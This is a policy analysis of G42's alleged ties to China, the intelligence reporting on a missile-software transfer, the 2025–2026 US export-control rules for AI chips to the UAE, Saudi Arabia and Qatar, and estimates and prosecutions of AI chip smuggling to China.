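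Company records and G42's admissions have since confirmed many of the business ties behind the 2023 warnings. No public evidence shows that Americans' genetic data reached Beijing through G42.

### The missile report

The Financial Times story of October 25, 2025, was more serious because it described an alleged transfer. The newspaper reported that US agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had provided technology that China used to extend the range of two air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and the PL-17. Two sources said the technology went to Huawei, and two said it included software to optimize the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. US officials believed the improvement would give Chinese fighter jets more time to target American ones in a war over Taiwan.

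Even if the transfer happened, much about it is unclear. The newspaper's sources did not say exactly what the technology was. The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech that Pakistan used* (2025) notes that G42 has expanded into mapping, aeronautics and satellites, and software from any of these fields could have had a civilian purpose. US officials disagreed about whether G42 knew it would be helping the Chinese military. The UAE may not have broken any law.

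G42 was founded only in 2018, so it can't have been the main reason for China's lead in these missiles. A former CIA expert on the Chinese military told the Financial Times that China's arms industry spent the 2010s building and delivering missiles, including these two, with longer ranges than American ones. G42's software could have improved weapons that China already had, which would still be serious for pilots who might face them.

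G42 and Huawei both denied the story. G42 called it "false and defamatory allegations" from sources with questionable motives, and said its relationship with Huawei had covered only cloud services and had ended in 2023, according to EnterpriseAM's *THIS MORNING* (2025). Huawei said it had not provided or transferred any technology that could have served military purposes.

G42 had reason to question the sources' motives. Officials who served under Biden discussed three-year-old intelligence while the Trump administration was deciding whether to sell chips to G42, and some of them may have wanted to stop the sale. The intelligence could still be accurate, since people often leak true information for political reasons.

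It is unclear how the agencies learned of the transfer. In 2019, three former CIA officials told Reuters that the agency did not spy on the UAE's government, which critics called a dangerous blind spot, according to Dawn's version of the story. If that was still true in 2022, the information may have come from spying on the Chinese side. This is a guess, but it would explain why officials were surer about what Huawei received than about what G42 knew.

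"Intel was flashing red," one former official told the Financial Times. The intelligence prompted the White House to send senior people to tell Sheikh Tahnoon that his country had to choose between the US and China for AI. Raimondo reportedly warned Emirati officials, "one strike and you're out". The New York Times had described the same talks in 2023, so the two stories may draw partly on the same intelligence and shouldn't count as independent findings.

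Even so, the administration never put G42 on the Entity List and let the Microsoft deal go ahead in 2024. People who could read the classified reports evidently did not think the reports ruled out a deal, either because they doubted the missile claim or because they thought they could change G42's behavior.

Four days after the Financial Times story, FDD, a Washington national security institute, called for a stronger intelligence review of the transfer and suggested the government consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE. Three weeks later, the Commerce Department approved G42's first large purchase of chips. If officials reviewed the missile claim in between, they did not publish what they found.

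### The CIA officer in Abu Dhabi

The Wall Street Journal's story of July 19, 2026, covers the period when G42 was cutting its ties to China and centers on Jonny Gannon, a CIA veteran of more than two decades. Nasha Niva's *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American* gives the most detailed retelling.

In the spring of 2023, officials including Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, asked Sheikh Tahnoon to choose between the US and China. The sheikh came to the United States in June and agreed to a list of demands, including an independent audit to confirm that G42 had broken with its Chinese partners. Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* reports that Estevez later toured G42's headquarters and came away satisfied.

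Others in the administration had doubts, so the White House asked the CIA for its own judgment. NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path* reports that US intelligence believed Beijing was trying to use G42 to gain access to American technology and AI research. Burns sent Gannon to run the CIA station in Abu Dhabi under cover of an embassy job. Burns introduced him to the sheikh as an American working to free hostages after the October 7 attack on Israel. Gannon and the sheikh got on well, partly because both practiced Brazilian jiu-jitsu.

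Gannon collected information on G42 and, for more than six months, also told the sheikh what the company had to do to get American technology. Xiao promised Gannon that Americans could inspect G42's data centers and question its employees. When US intelligence found something that contradicted Xiao's promises, Gannon quietly told G42 or the Emirati authorities, and the problem soon disappeared.

So the agencies did find things that did not match what G42 was telling Washington, but none of the retellings describes them. They could have been anything from a forgotten Huawei contract to a secret transfer of software, since either would have contradicted Xiao. *无孔不入的间谍！美国媒体这篇报道，应引起警觉* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (环球时报), argues that despite its spying the US could not establish anything beyond normal business between G42 and China. That could be true even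 though G42 broke its promises, because it had promised to end business that was legal.

G42 told the Americans that it had removed Huawei equipment worth $150 million. One of its representatives gave CSIS researchers a figure more than ten times as high for the Chinese hardware it had scrapped. The smaller figure may cover only Huawei's equipment, or only the equipment's remaining value. But the gap is large enough that neither figure should be trusted much without an inventory.

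Gannon then flew to Washington to brief Raimondo and Brett McGurk, the White House's coordinator for the Middle East, which was unusual for a station chief. Supporters of the UAE on the National Security Council generally distrusted CIA analysts' assessments, so they called Gannon for his personal opinion and gave him messages for the sheikh. This suggests that the analysts had a more negative view of G42 than he did. The story does not include the CIA's overall conclusion about G42.

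In June 2024 Gannon flew back to Washington with Sheikh Tahnoon on the Emirati royal family's Boeing 787. At the sheikh's estate in Virginia, Xiao warned American officials that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek could soon threaten the US lead unless they cooperated with G42. The Americans began arguing in front of their hosts. Xiao's warning about DeepSeek was sound, since the company released a model that shocked Silicon Valley seven months later, but it had no bearing on whether G42 was trustworthy.

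Critics inside the government thought that Gannon had grown too close to the Emiratis and had helped Washington overlook signs of G42's continuing ties to China, according to NEWSru.co.il's *WSJ* (2026). He retired from the CIA in the summer of 2025, as his biography at the Middle East Institute confirms, and began introducing American executives to Emirati officials. Gamie (2026), in *Deep diplomacy*, an article very critical of the UAE, adds that Gannon courted G42 as a possible client. Because he did this after the mission, it does not show that he misjudged the company in 2023 or 2024, but outsiders can't treat him as a disinterested witness now.

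Gamie found no public response to the story from the CIA or the Office of the Director of National Intelligence by July 22, 2026.

### What Congress added

Members of Congress have repeated these claims in official documents, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is. *American National Security for Sale*, a 2026 report by Senate Banking Committee Democrats that is mainly about the Trump family's business with Sheikh Tahnoon, stated that US intelligence had "raised the alarm" about G42. Its footnotes for claims about G42 and China cite the New York Times, the Financial Times, Bloomberg and a press release about Gallagher's letter. The senators' staff cited no testimony, intelligence documents or interviews of their own.

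They also changed a detail from the Financial Times article they cited, writing that officials had "reportedly caught the firm providing U.S. technology" that improved China's missiles. The Week, Middle East Eye and EnterpriseAM, which all summarized that article, describe the technology only as G42's or the UAE's. The difference matters legally because Huawei was already on the Entity List, so sending it controlled American technology would probably have required a US license, while G42 might have been free to share software it had written itself.

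In July 2024, the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) and the select committee that Gallagher had led wrote to the White House, alleging that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to Chinese-linked entities, including some that were working to evade US sanctions and export controls. The later newspaper reports did not make this claim. The letter came seven months after Xiao announced the break with Chinese hardware, and its allegation is among the few public claims about G42's conduct after that announcement. However, an "affiliate" might be a company that G42 barely controlled, as Gallagher's list of 13 companies had shown.

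The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party also asked the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, for an official assessment of G42's ties to the Chinese party, army and state. The request suggests that the lawmakers did not already have one. Around the time Congress was looking into the Microsoft deal, the UAE blocked meetings between G42 and congressional staff, according to WebJosh's *UAE blocks meetings between AI firm G42 and U.S. congressional staffers*, a repost of a Reuters story. UAE officials may have been offended, or they may not have wanted staffers who distrusted G42 to question the company's executives.

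### Had G42 changed?

US agencies probably had a report in 2022 about G42, Huawei and missiles, because several people described it to the Financial Times. It is much less certain that the report was accurate, because intelligence reports are sometimes wrong and nobody outside the government can examine this one.

Even if the intelligence was accurate, it concerns software that changed hands in or before 2022, when G42 still worked openly with Huawei and the Abu Dhabi campus did not exist. Because most of the same people still run G42, it is relevant to whether they would let sensitive technology reach China, but it doesn't directly show whether they would risk a campus worth tens of billions of dollars to do it again.

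There is a good case that G42 reformed under pressure. Fortune (2024) notes that it announced its break with Chinese suppliers within weeks of the New York Times story, and Microsoft's staff saw the Huawei equipment removed. Even Gallagher said he was glad when G42 reported selling its Chinese shares, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024). Two US administrations then approved chips for its data centers. On this reading, the missile software dates from a time when G42 was working with both China and the US, and the company later gave up China because the US had better chips.

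There is also evidence that G42 hid what it needed to hide. Gallagher praised the sale before Bloomberg reported that another of the sheikh's firms had taken over the fund. While Xiao was making his promises, US intelligence kept finding information that contradicted them. A former senior US official told Middle East Eye in late 2025 that he did not think the UAE would be loyal to the United States.

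G42 may have cut some ties to China and hidden others. Removing the Huawei servers was expensive and visible, so it is hard to explain as pure deception. Private contacts, research and investments are much easier to hide, and the public evidence does not strongly indicate whether G42 ended these or hid them.

Gannon's hints make the question harder to answer. Each time he told the Emiratis about a problem, they also learned something about what the CIA could see. G42 could then end the contact with China or move it somewhere less visible, and either way the problem would disappear from the agency's reports. So if US intelligence has found little on G42 since 2024, that is weaker evidence of good behavior than it would have been without the hints.

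## On what terms may Gulf operators receive US chips?

American suppliers can ship AI chips to G42 in the UAE without a US government license until April 6, 2027. They can also ship without a license, with no end date, to the Emirati government and to eight large American companies with sites in the country. Suppliers still need a license to ship advanced chips to anyone else in the UAE, or to any buyer in Saudi Arabia or Qatar. The US government has loosened its terms for the UAE considerably since 2023, and it has published very little about the security conditions it attached.

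### Licenses and the Microsoft deal

The US sorts countries into lettered groups for export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the rules, long kept the UAE in group D:4, its list of countries that raise concerns about missile technology. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and China were on the same list.

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its chip controls to more countries, including Gulf states, through *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), as described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. BIS chose the countries by group. One group was D:4, a missile-related list that includes the United Arab Emirates, so the controls covered data centers in Abu Dhabi.

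From then on, anyone who wanted to send advanced chips to the Gulf had to tell BIS what they were shipping, who would receive it and how the recipient would use it. BIS could refuse the shipment or approve it with conditions.

Microsoft and G42 added a private contract to this system. Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in April 2024 gave its president, Brad Smith, a seat on G42's board. G42 moved work onto Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, and Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology. Microsoft said the deal was backed by a binding agreement with the US and Emirati governments, which it called the first of its kind.

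The parties have not published that agreement, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from Microsoft. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, so it would not have to rely on Emirati courts.

This arrangement makes Microsoft the first line of enforcement. Microsoft has good reasons to take the job seriously, because it needs US permission for its own shipments and would share the blame for a leak. But it is also a shareholder in G42 and rents space in G42's buildings, so accusing G42 of a breach would hurt its own interests. It is unclear whether the agreement covers chips that G42 buys directly from Nvidia. This matters much more now that G42 can buy its own chips than it did in 2024, when the US had approved chips only for a facility that Microsoft ran itself.

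### The caps that never applied

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many chips most countries could import. The basic limit for each Gulf state would have been roughly 50,000 H100-class chips through 2027, with more allowed for countries that signed security agreements and for approved cloud companies. Exporters would have had to comply with most of the rule from May 15, 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally repealed it in November 2026. A GB300 has more than twice the computing power of an H100, so the 35,000 GB300s that the US approved for G42 in November 2025 would alone have exceeded the UAE's basic limit.

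### The unpublished conditions of November 2025

The Commerce Department has not published the "rigorous security and reporting requirements" it attached to its November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain. The law firm Morgan Lewis describes them only in broad terms. Its *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) says that earlier authorizations came with requirements covering physical security, cybersecurity and diversion, and that some Emirati companies built compliance systems to meet them.

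The public therefore can't tell whether G42 has to name its customers to the US government, how often it reports, whether American inspectors can arrive unannounced, or what G42 would lose by breaking a condition. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing details of a site's guards and network defenses would help a thief. But the government could publish the reporting duties and penalties without that risk.

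Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told a congressional hearing that by February 2026 G42 had agreed to build a system that would let US officials check who was using its clusters. Only the outline of this commitment is public.

Democrats at the same hearing asked why G42 had received its chips at all. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon had bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency venture of the Trump family, shortly before Trump returned to office. Helberg denied that the purchase had won the UAE anything, saying that the US wants to export AI chips anyway. TNW notes that there has been no finding of improper conduct. However, officials have not published the terms of the deal, which makes it harder to believe that they bargained hard over security.

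### Who can receive chips under the July 2026 rule

BIS replaced most of this case-by-case licensing for the UAE with a rule published in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, which took effect on July 10, 2026. It issued the rule as final without first asking for public comments.

*Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives reasons that are mostly about the alliance. It cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, which the US had previously given only to India, and its support for American interests, including during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. The UAE also reaffirmed its promise to match its data center projects with investment in American ones. BIS mentioned the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion, and it keeps an export control officer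 in the country, but it cited no inspection or audit of G42.

The rule moved the UAE from group D:4 to group A:5, which includes India, South Korea and many European countries. This alone would have ended the license requirement for AI chips for nearly everyone in the UAE, because BIS does not enforce it for countries in A:5. BIS therefore wrote a separate license requirement for the UAE, covering the most powerful chips and a weaker class, and exempted certain recipients by name. *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (Squire Patton Boggs, 2026) points out that press reports overlooked this requirement when they said the UAE could now get advanced computing hardware without a license.

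The exemption applies only if the ultimate consignee (the shipment's final recipient) and every end user are approved entities. BIS approved three sets of entities.

The approval first covers UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces. It does not cover state-owned companies or the government's contractors and grantees, so a state telecom company such as e& would have to apply separately. It is striking that the armed forces are included, because the Emirati air force trained with China's in Xinjiang as recently as 2024. No public evidence suggests that the military plans a large AI cluster, but its suppliers would not need a license for one.

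BIS also approved two Emirati companies, G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42. It extended the approvals of American companies to all their subsidiaries but did not do the same for G42. G42's entry lists one subsidiary, G42 Cloud Technology, and neither Khazna, which builds the data centers, nor Presight appears anywhere. On a plain reading, a supplier would not need a license to send chips to G42 or Core42 in a building that Khazna runs, but would need one to send them to Khazna itself.

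The American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. SoftBank, a partner of OpenAI and Oracle in Stargate UAE, is not on the list. Unlike G42 and Core42, the eight American companies can also import other sensitive goods, such as thermal cameras to guard a data center, without individual licenses.

MGX, Sheikh Tahnoon's AI fund, is not on the list, but BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX for chips and servers. Morgan Lewis points out that this sentence is in the rule's non-binding introduction, so a supplier still needs a license for each transaction. Even if BIS approves nearly every application, officials will see each one before the chips move and can add conditions.

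Other companies in the UAE can ask to join the list, and Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) suggests that they consider it. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments normally help review export licenses, but BIS gave them no stated role here. Thirty days is also a short time to trace the ownership of a company with shareholders in several countries.

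| Recipient | License needed for advanced AI chips? | End date of the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | No | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Eight US companies and their subsidiaries, in the UAE | No | None |
| MGX | Yes, with favorable review promised | – |
| Other companies in the UAE, including state-owned ones | Yes, but they can apply for approval | – |
| Humain and other recipients in Saudi Arabia | Yes | – |
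| Recipients in Qatar | Yes | – |

The rule does not limit the number of chips. It is unclear whether the two governments still treat the annual figures in their preliminary 2025 agreement as binding.

BIS also attached no security or reporting conditions to the exemption for chips. The November 2025 conditions presumably still apply to the chips that G42 bought under that approval. It is unclear whether they apply to chips that arrive without a license, which matters more because those could in time be most of G42's stock. G42's other agreements, with Microsoft and with the US government, may impose similar conditions on those chips. Morgan Lewis expects the earlier requirements to shape what American officials look for from Emirati companies. But BIS would find it harder to punish a company for falling short of those expectations than for breaking a license condition.

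BIS estimated that the rule would save exporters only about 50 license applications a year. The larger benefit to suppliers was the assurance that they could ship without waiting for a licensing decision. In return, the US government gave up its chance to review each large order in advance.

### What approval does not override

G42's place on the list does not let it pass chips on freely. BIS wrote that approval "does not overcome" the license requirements in part 744 of its regulations, which depend on how an item will be used or who will use it, whatever the country. Part 744 includes the Entity List and the controls on weapons programs. If an American supplier knew that G42 planned to pass servers on to Huawei, the supplier would still need a license to ship them.

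Chip licensing also depends on ownership. BIS requires a license to supply any company whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of owners, is headquartered in China. Being in Dubai therefore doesn't exempt a Chinese company's office from the license requirement. Since November 2026, part 744 has also included a control on large-scale remote use of chips by Chinese companies, and G42's approval does not override that control either.

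These prohibitions depend heavily on what the people involved know. Morgan Lewis warns that under US export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by ignoring obvious warning signs. But a supplier that sees no warning signs can ship the chips, and BIS may hear of a problem only after they have arrived. Under individual licensing, officials had a chance to spot the problem before the chips were shipped.

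The July approval requires that "all end users" be approved, but G42 can probably still rent its chips to customers who are not on the list. US rules define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the exported item, and a customer who rents computing time over a network never receives the chip.

### Must G42 become American?

The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. In its introduction to the rule, BIS explained that if the two fail to "become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep their approved status.

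The binding text behind this deadline covers only the exemption's expiry and does not mention G42 becoming American. A change of ownership would therefore not extend the exemption by itself, because BIS would still have to issue a notice. BIS could extend it even if G42 had not changed at all, either through such a notice or through the 30-day application process open to any Emirati company.

If the exemption lapsed, suppliers would need licenses to send G42 more chips, but the rule does not require G42 to return the ones it has. G42 therefore has good reason to get as many as it can before April. This weakens the deadline as a threat, although G42 still has most of a five-gigawatt campus to fill and will need chips for years.

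G42 seems to be taking the deadline seriously. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). In early September Bloomberg reported exploratory talks with investors about raising billions of dollars, according to Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026).

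A day later, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to TNW, which cited Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The options included bringing in an American majority shareholder or setting up a new entity in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment on confidential discussions. No sale seems to have become public since.

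BIS has not explained what makes a company a US company, and Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define the term. BIS could look at where the parent company is incorporated, where it is headquartered, or who owns and controls it. The choice matters because, if incorporation were enough, G42 could put a Delaware holding company on top of its present structure and Sheikh Tahnoon could still control everything beneath it.

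An American majority owner would change more. It could inspect G42's accounts, replace its managers and decide which customers it accepts. US courts could easily reach American directors and executives, and Congress could easily subpoena them. If the buyer were a company like Microsoft, covering up a leak would also put its own export business at risk. Minority stakes, such as those Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake already hold in G42, achieve much less.

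Even after a full American takeover, the chips would still be in Abu Dhabi and subject to Emirati law. Many of the same people would presumably still work there, and Sheikh Tahnoon would still be the national security adviser of the country where they live, whether or not he owned the company. A takeover would also not add a legal barrier to smuggling, because US export rules apply to the chips regardless of who owns them and already prohibit sending them on to China without a license.

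The eight American companies on BIS's list are listed with no end date, and an American-owned G42 would surely ask for the same treatment. TNW argues that this is why American ownership attracts G42, but it goes too far in calling such ownership the only structure that does not need renewing, since BIS can amend the list at any time and could remove an American company. Without an expiry date, the US would lose a regular occasion to review G42's behavior. That could be worthwhile if Americans genuinely controlled the company, but not if a new holding company left the same people in charge.

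### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Neither Saudi Arabia nor Qatar has the UAE's exemption, so the license requirement for advanced chips still covers them. Until November 2026, the unenforced Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations, so the requirement formally applied worldwide, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had announced that it would enforce it only for certain country groups and for companies with Chinese parents. That month, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed the text to match this practice. It restores the license requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Saudi Arabia and Qatar have long been in D:4, which the UAE left in July.

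American companies also need licenses for chips in Saudi Arabia, because the July list covers only the UAE. Amazon can fill a data hall in Abu Dhabi without a license, but it needs one for the chips in its planned Saudi "AI Zone", as does xAI for its site with Humain.

The November rule makes the Saudi position look stricter still. BIS added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. But it exempted chips going to American companies in those five countries if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The exemption does not cover the D:4 countries, so xAI may find it easier to send chips to Malaysia than to Saudi Arabia.

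Humain wants far more chips than the US approved in November 2025, so it will need many more approvals, and BIS can use each one to demand information or set conditions. BIS could, for instance, ask whether MiniMax used Humain's chips to train its Arabic model, or require Humain to turn away Chinese AI developers as customers. The US has given up most of that leverage over G42 until April.

Saudi Arabia may not stay on these terms for long. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer planned to write a worldwide replacement for the Diffusion Rule. The law firm Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template if the US offers similar treatment to other Gulf partners. Humain would be the obvious Saudi company to list under such a rule.

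The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also downgrade countries. In the November rule, it warned that it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion of the new controls, and that it might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status under its regulations. The UAE now has more to lose from a downgrade than any of its neighbors.

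## Could chips be moved from a Gulf campus to China?

Chips bound for the Gulf could end up in China, but diverting them on the way to a campus would be much easier than taking them out of a working one. In nearly all the known smuggling to China, companies, mostly in Southeast Asia, bought servers under false pretences and sent them on. No court case or published investigation seems to document AI chips reaching China through the UAE, though an anonymous source told Reuters that smugglers had used the country. A small leak of chips from the Gulf would add little to what China already gets by smuggling, or to what the US is now willing to consider selling it.

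In a false sale, a company orders chips for a data center that doesn't exist or doesn't need them, and ships them to China. Guards at a campus can't prevent this, because the chips never arrive. Taking chips out of a working campus means disconnecting machines that somebody is probably using and paying for, then getting them past the staff and through customs.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

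Nobody has a direct count of the AI chips smuggled into China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, gives one of the first careful estimates. It puts the number for 2024 at about 140,000, but allows for anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The researchers extrapolated from cases that journalists had reported. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for chips that the US does not allow China to buy.

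The model covered two kinds of smuggler. Some use shell companies to buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers. Others set up a real cloud company, buy chips in bulk from the manufacturers and re-export some of them. The cloud company is closer to what critics fear from a Gulf campus, because it has a genuine reason to own the chips.

More recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The central estimate would be about a third of the AI computing power in China. Smuggling rose from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to about 480,000 in 2025. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated a total of 452,000.

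Epoch AI based its figure on two estimates. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and journalists described as diverted or missing, and got almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never arrived and smuggling that nobody had noticed, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it estimated how much dealers were selling inside China, where selling these chips is legal, and got about 700,000.

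The two results are close, but they share some cases and both depend on guesswork. Epoch AI assumed that the public knows of about a quarter of all diversion, but thought the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. Even the low end of its estimate is a lot of diverted chips, so US controls must be leaking badly somewhere.

### The prosecutions

The largest US case shows how quickly chips can move. *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2026 press release from the Department of Justice, accuses a co-founder of an American server maker and two other men of using a Southeast Asian company to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of those servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At the average price implied by Epoch AI's figures for the case, that would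 be about 16,000 chips.

Prosecutors also say the defendants deceived the manufacturer's compliance staff and tried to deceive US government inspectors. According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), one of the three, a contractor linked to the server maker Super Micro, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, so at least part of the prosecutors' account is more than an allegation.

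That same month, US authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owns a small technology company in California, for allegedly smuggling GPU servers. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) quotes an FBI official as saying that Lui allegedly sold the servers to the Chinese government. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that the servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, and that two Malaysian shipping companies paid Lui's firm more than $176 million.

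*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal 2026), an article on a small technology news site, lists eleven defendants in four cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026. The article's $974 million total can't include all of the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case. In each of the four cases, a front company bought the chips legally from American suppliers, and a broker in Southeast Asia sent them on to China. None of the cases involved taking chips out of a large working data center.

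Customs officers catch some smuggled shipments, but probably not many. Malaysia stopped one worth $12.2 million, according to the Associated Press's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). But China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling is one possible explanation for the gap of more than $3 billion.

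### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, is the closest known parallel to a Gulf operator because it filled real data centers with Nvidia chips and served real customers. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports that Epoch AI quotes. That left about 50,000 unaccounted for. Some or all of them may have been in storage or on their way to a site, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none reached China.

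On November 23, 2026, the US put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List. BIS will by default deny licenses to supply them, according to International Business Times' *US Blacklists Nvidia-Linked Firm Over China Chip Fears* (2026). BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were "being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). It did not say that Megaspeed had diverted anything, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

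Singapore has investigated whether servers declared for Malaysia went on to another country, and Malaysia is looking into it too, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

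Washington hesitated to blacklist a three-year-old cloud company, and it would probably hesitate much longer to blacklist G42, which belongs to the national security adviser of an ally and is building data centers for OpenAI.

### Would a Gulf campus behave like these companies?

G42 and Humain would risk far more than they could earn by smuggling chips. By contrast, the companies in the court cases had little to lose, and reselling chips was most or all of their business. Smuggled chips can sell for up to about twice the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, and Megaspeed's imported chips cost about $34,000 each. At those prices, the profit on 5,000 smuggled chips would be at most about $170 million, while Stargate UAE alone is supposed to cost $30 billion. The newest chips cost more, but not enough to make smuggling a sensible business for the campus's owner.

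American tenants are another obstacle. If somebody unplugged racks that OpenAI was using, OpenAI's engineers would see the machines fail almost immediately and would want to know why. The same applies to a hall that Microsoft or Amazon runs, but much less to chips that G42 owns and uses itself.

Employees also don't necessarily share the owner's incentives. A purchasing manager on an ordinary salary could get rich by selling a few hundred chips. And a government can have motives other than money; the UAE, for instance, might want to do China a favor or repay one.

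In some ways, a large, respectable operator would make better cover than a front company. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case say the Southeast Asian buyer could not have stored or used all the servers it ordered, which should have raised suspicion. G42 could order hundreds of thousands of chips for its campus without looking suspicious.

If G42 stocks up on chips before its exemption expires in April 2027, it may have to store some of them in a warehouse for months, because much of the campus is not built yet. The chips would probably be easiest to steal or resell then, because no tenant would be using them and notice they were gone.

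Chips will also leave the campuses when operators replace them after some years, and there will be buyers for the old ones. Under today's rules, sending used chips to China would still require a US license. But dealers would be handling tens of thousands of used chips at about the same time, and by then American officials may be paying less attention to them.

### Has it already happened through the UAE?

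The only public lead seems to be one sentence from early 2025. The Diplomat's *Is China's DeepSeek Using Smuggled AI Chips From Singapore* (2025) relays an anonymous Reuters source's claim that organized smuggling of AI chips to China had been tracked out of Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The article gives no names, quantities or dates for the smuggling from the UAE. Later events supported the claim about Malaysia, which makes the claim about the UAE somewhat more believable.

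Diversion to China through the UAE is plausible because many goods pass through Emirati ports and airports on their way to other countries. In its July 2026 rule in the Federal Register, BIS wrote that it works with the UAE to keep "illicit procurement networks" from exploiting the country's transport links and its new status under US rules.

The lack of Emirati court cases is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppliers have needed a license to send advanced chips to the UAE since 2023, but in practice they did not need one for Malaysia or Singapore until November 2026. A smuggler with a choice would have picked a country where no American official had to approve the sale, which may be the main reason the known cases cluster in Southeast Asia.

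Shipments to Malaysia and Singapore now generally need licenses, while those to the UAE's government agencies, G42 and Core42 do not. Smugglers who have lost their easiest routes will look for new ones, and an Emirati buyer with an exemption would be valuable to them. The UAE's absence from the five countries BIS named in November as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion is little evidence that the risk there is low, because most Emirati companies already needed a license under the July rule.

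The July rule could help smugglers because BIS has to approve the final recipient and end users of the chips, but apparently not the dealers and freight companies in between. Middlemen carried out most of the known smuggling. If a dealer ordered chips for an Emirati ministry, the American supplier would have to find out itself whether the ministry really wanted them.

Comparing Emirati and Chinese trade statistics, as Epoch AI did for Malaysia, would be useful. A large gap would show investigators where to look, although it would not prove smuggling.

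### Are the racks too big to lose?

In 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that modern AI servers are too large to disappear. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72 chips, so the 35,000 chips that the US approved for G42 in November 2025 would fill about 490 racks. Each rack weighs more than a ton and depends on the building's power supply and liquid cooling. Nobody could remove one from a busy data hall unnoticed, and an inspector could count them all in about a day.

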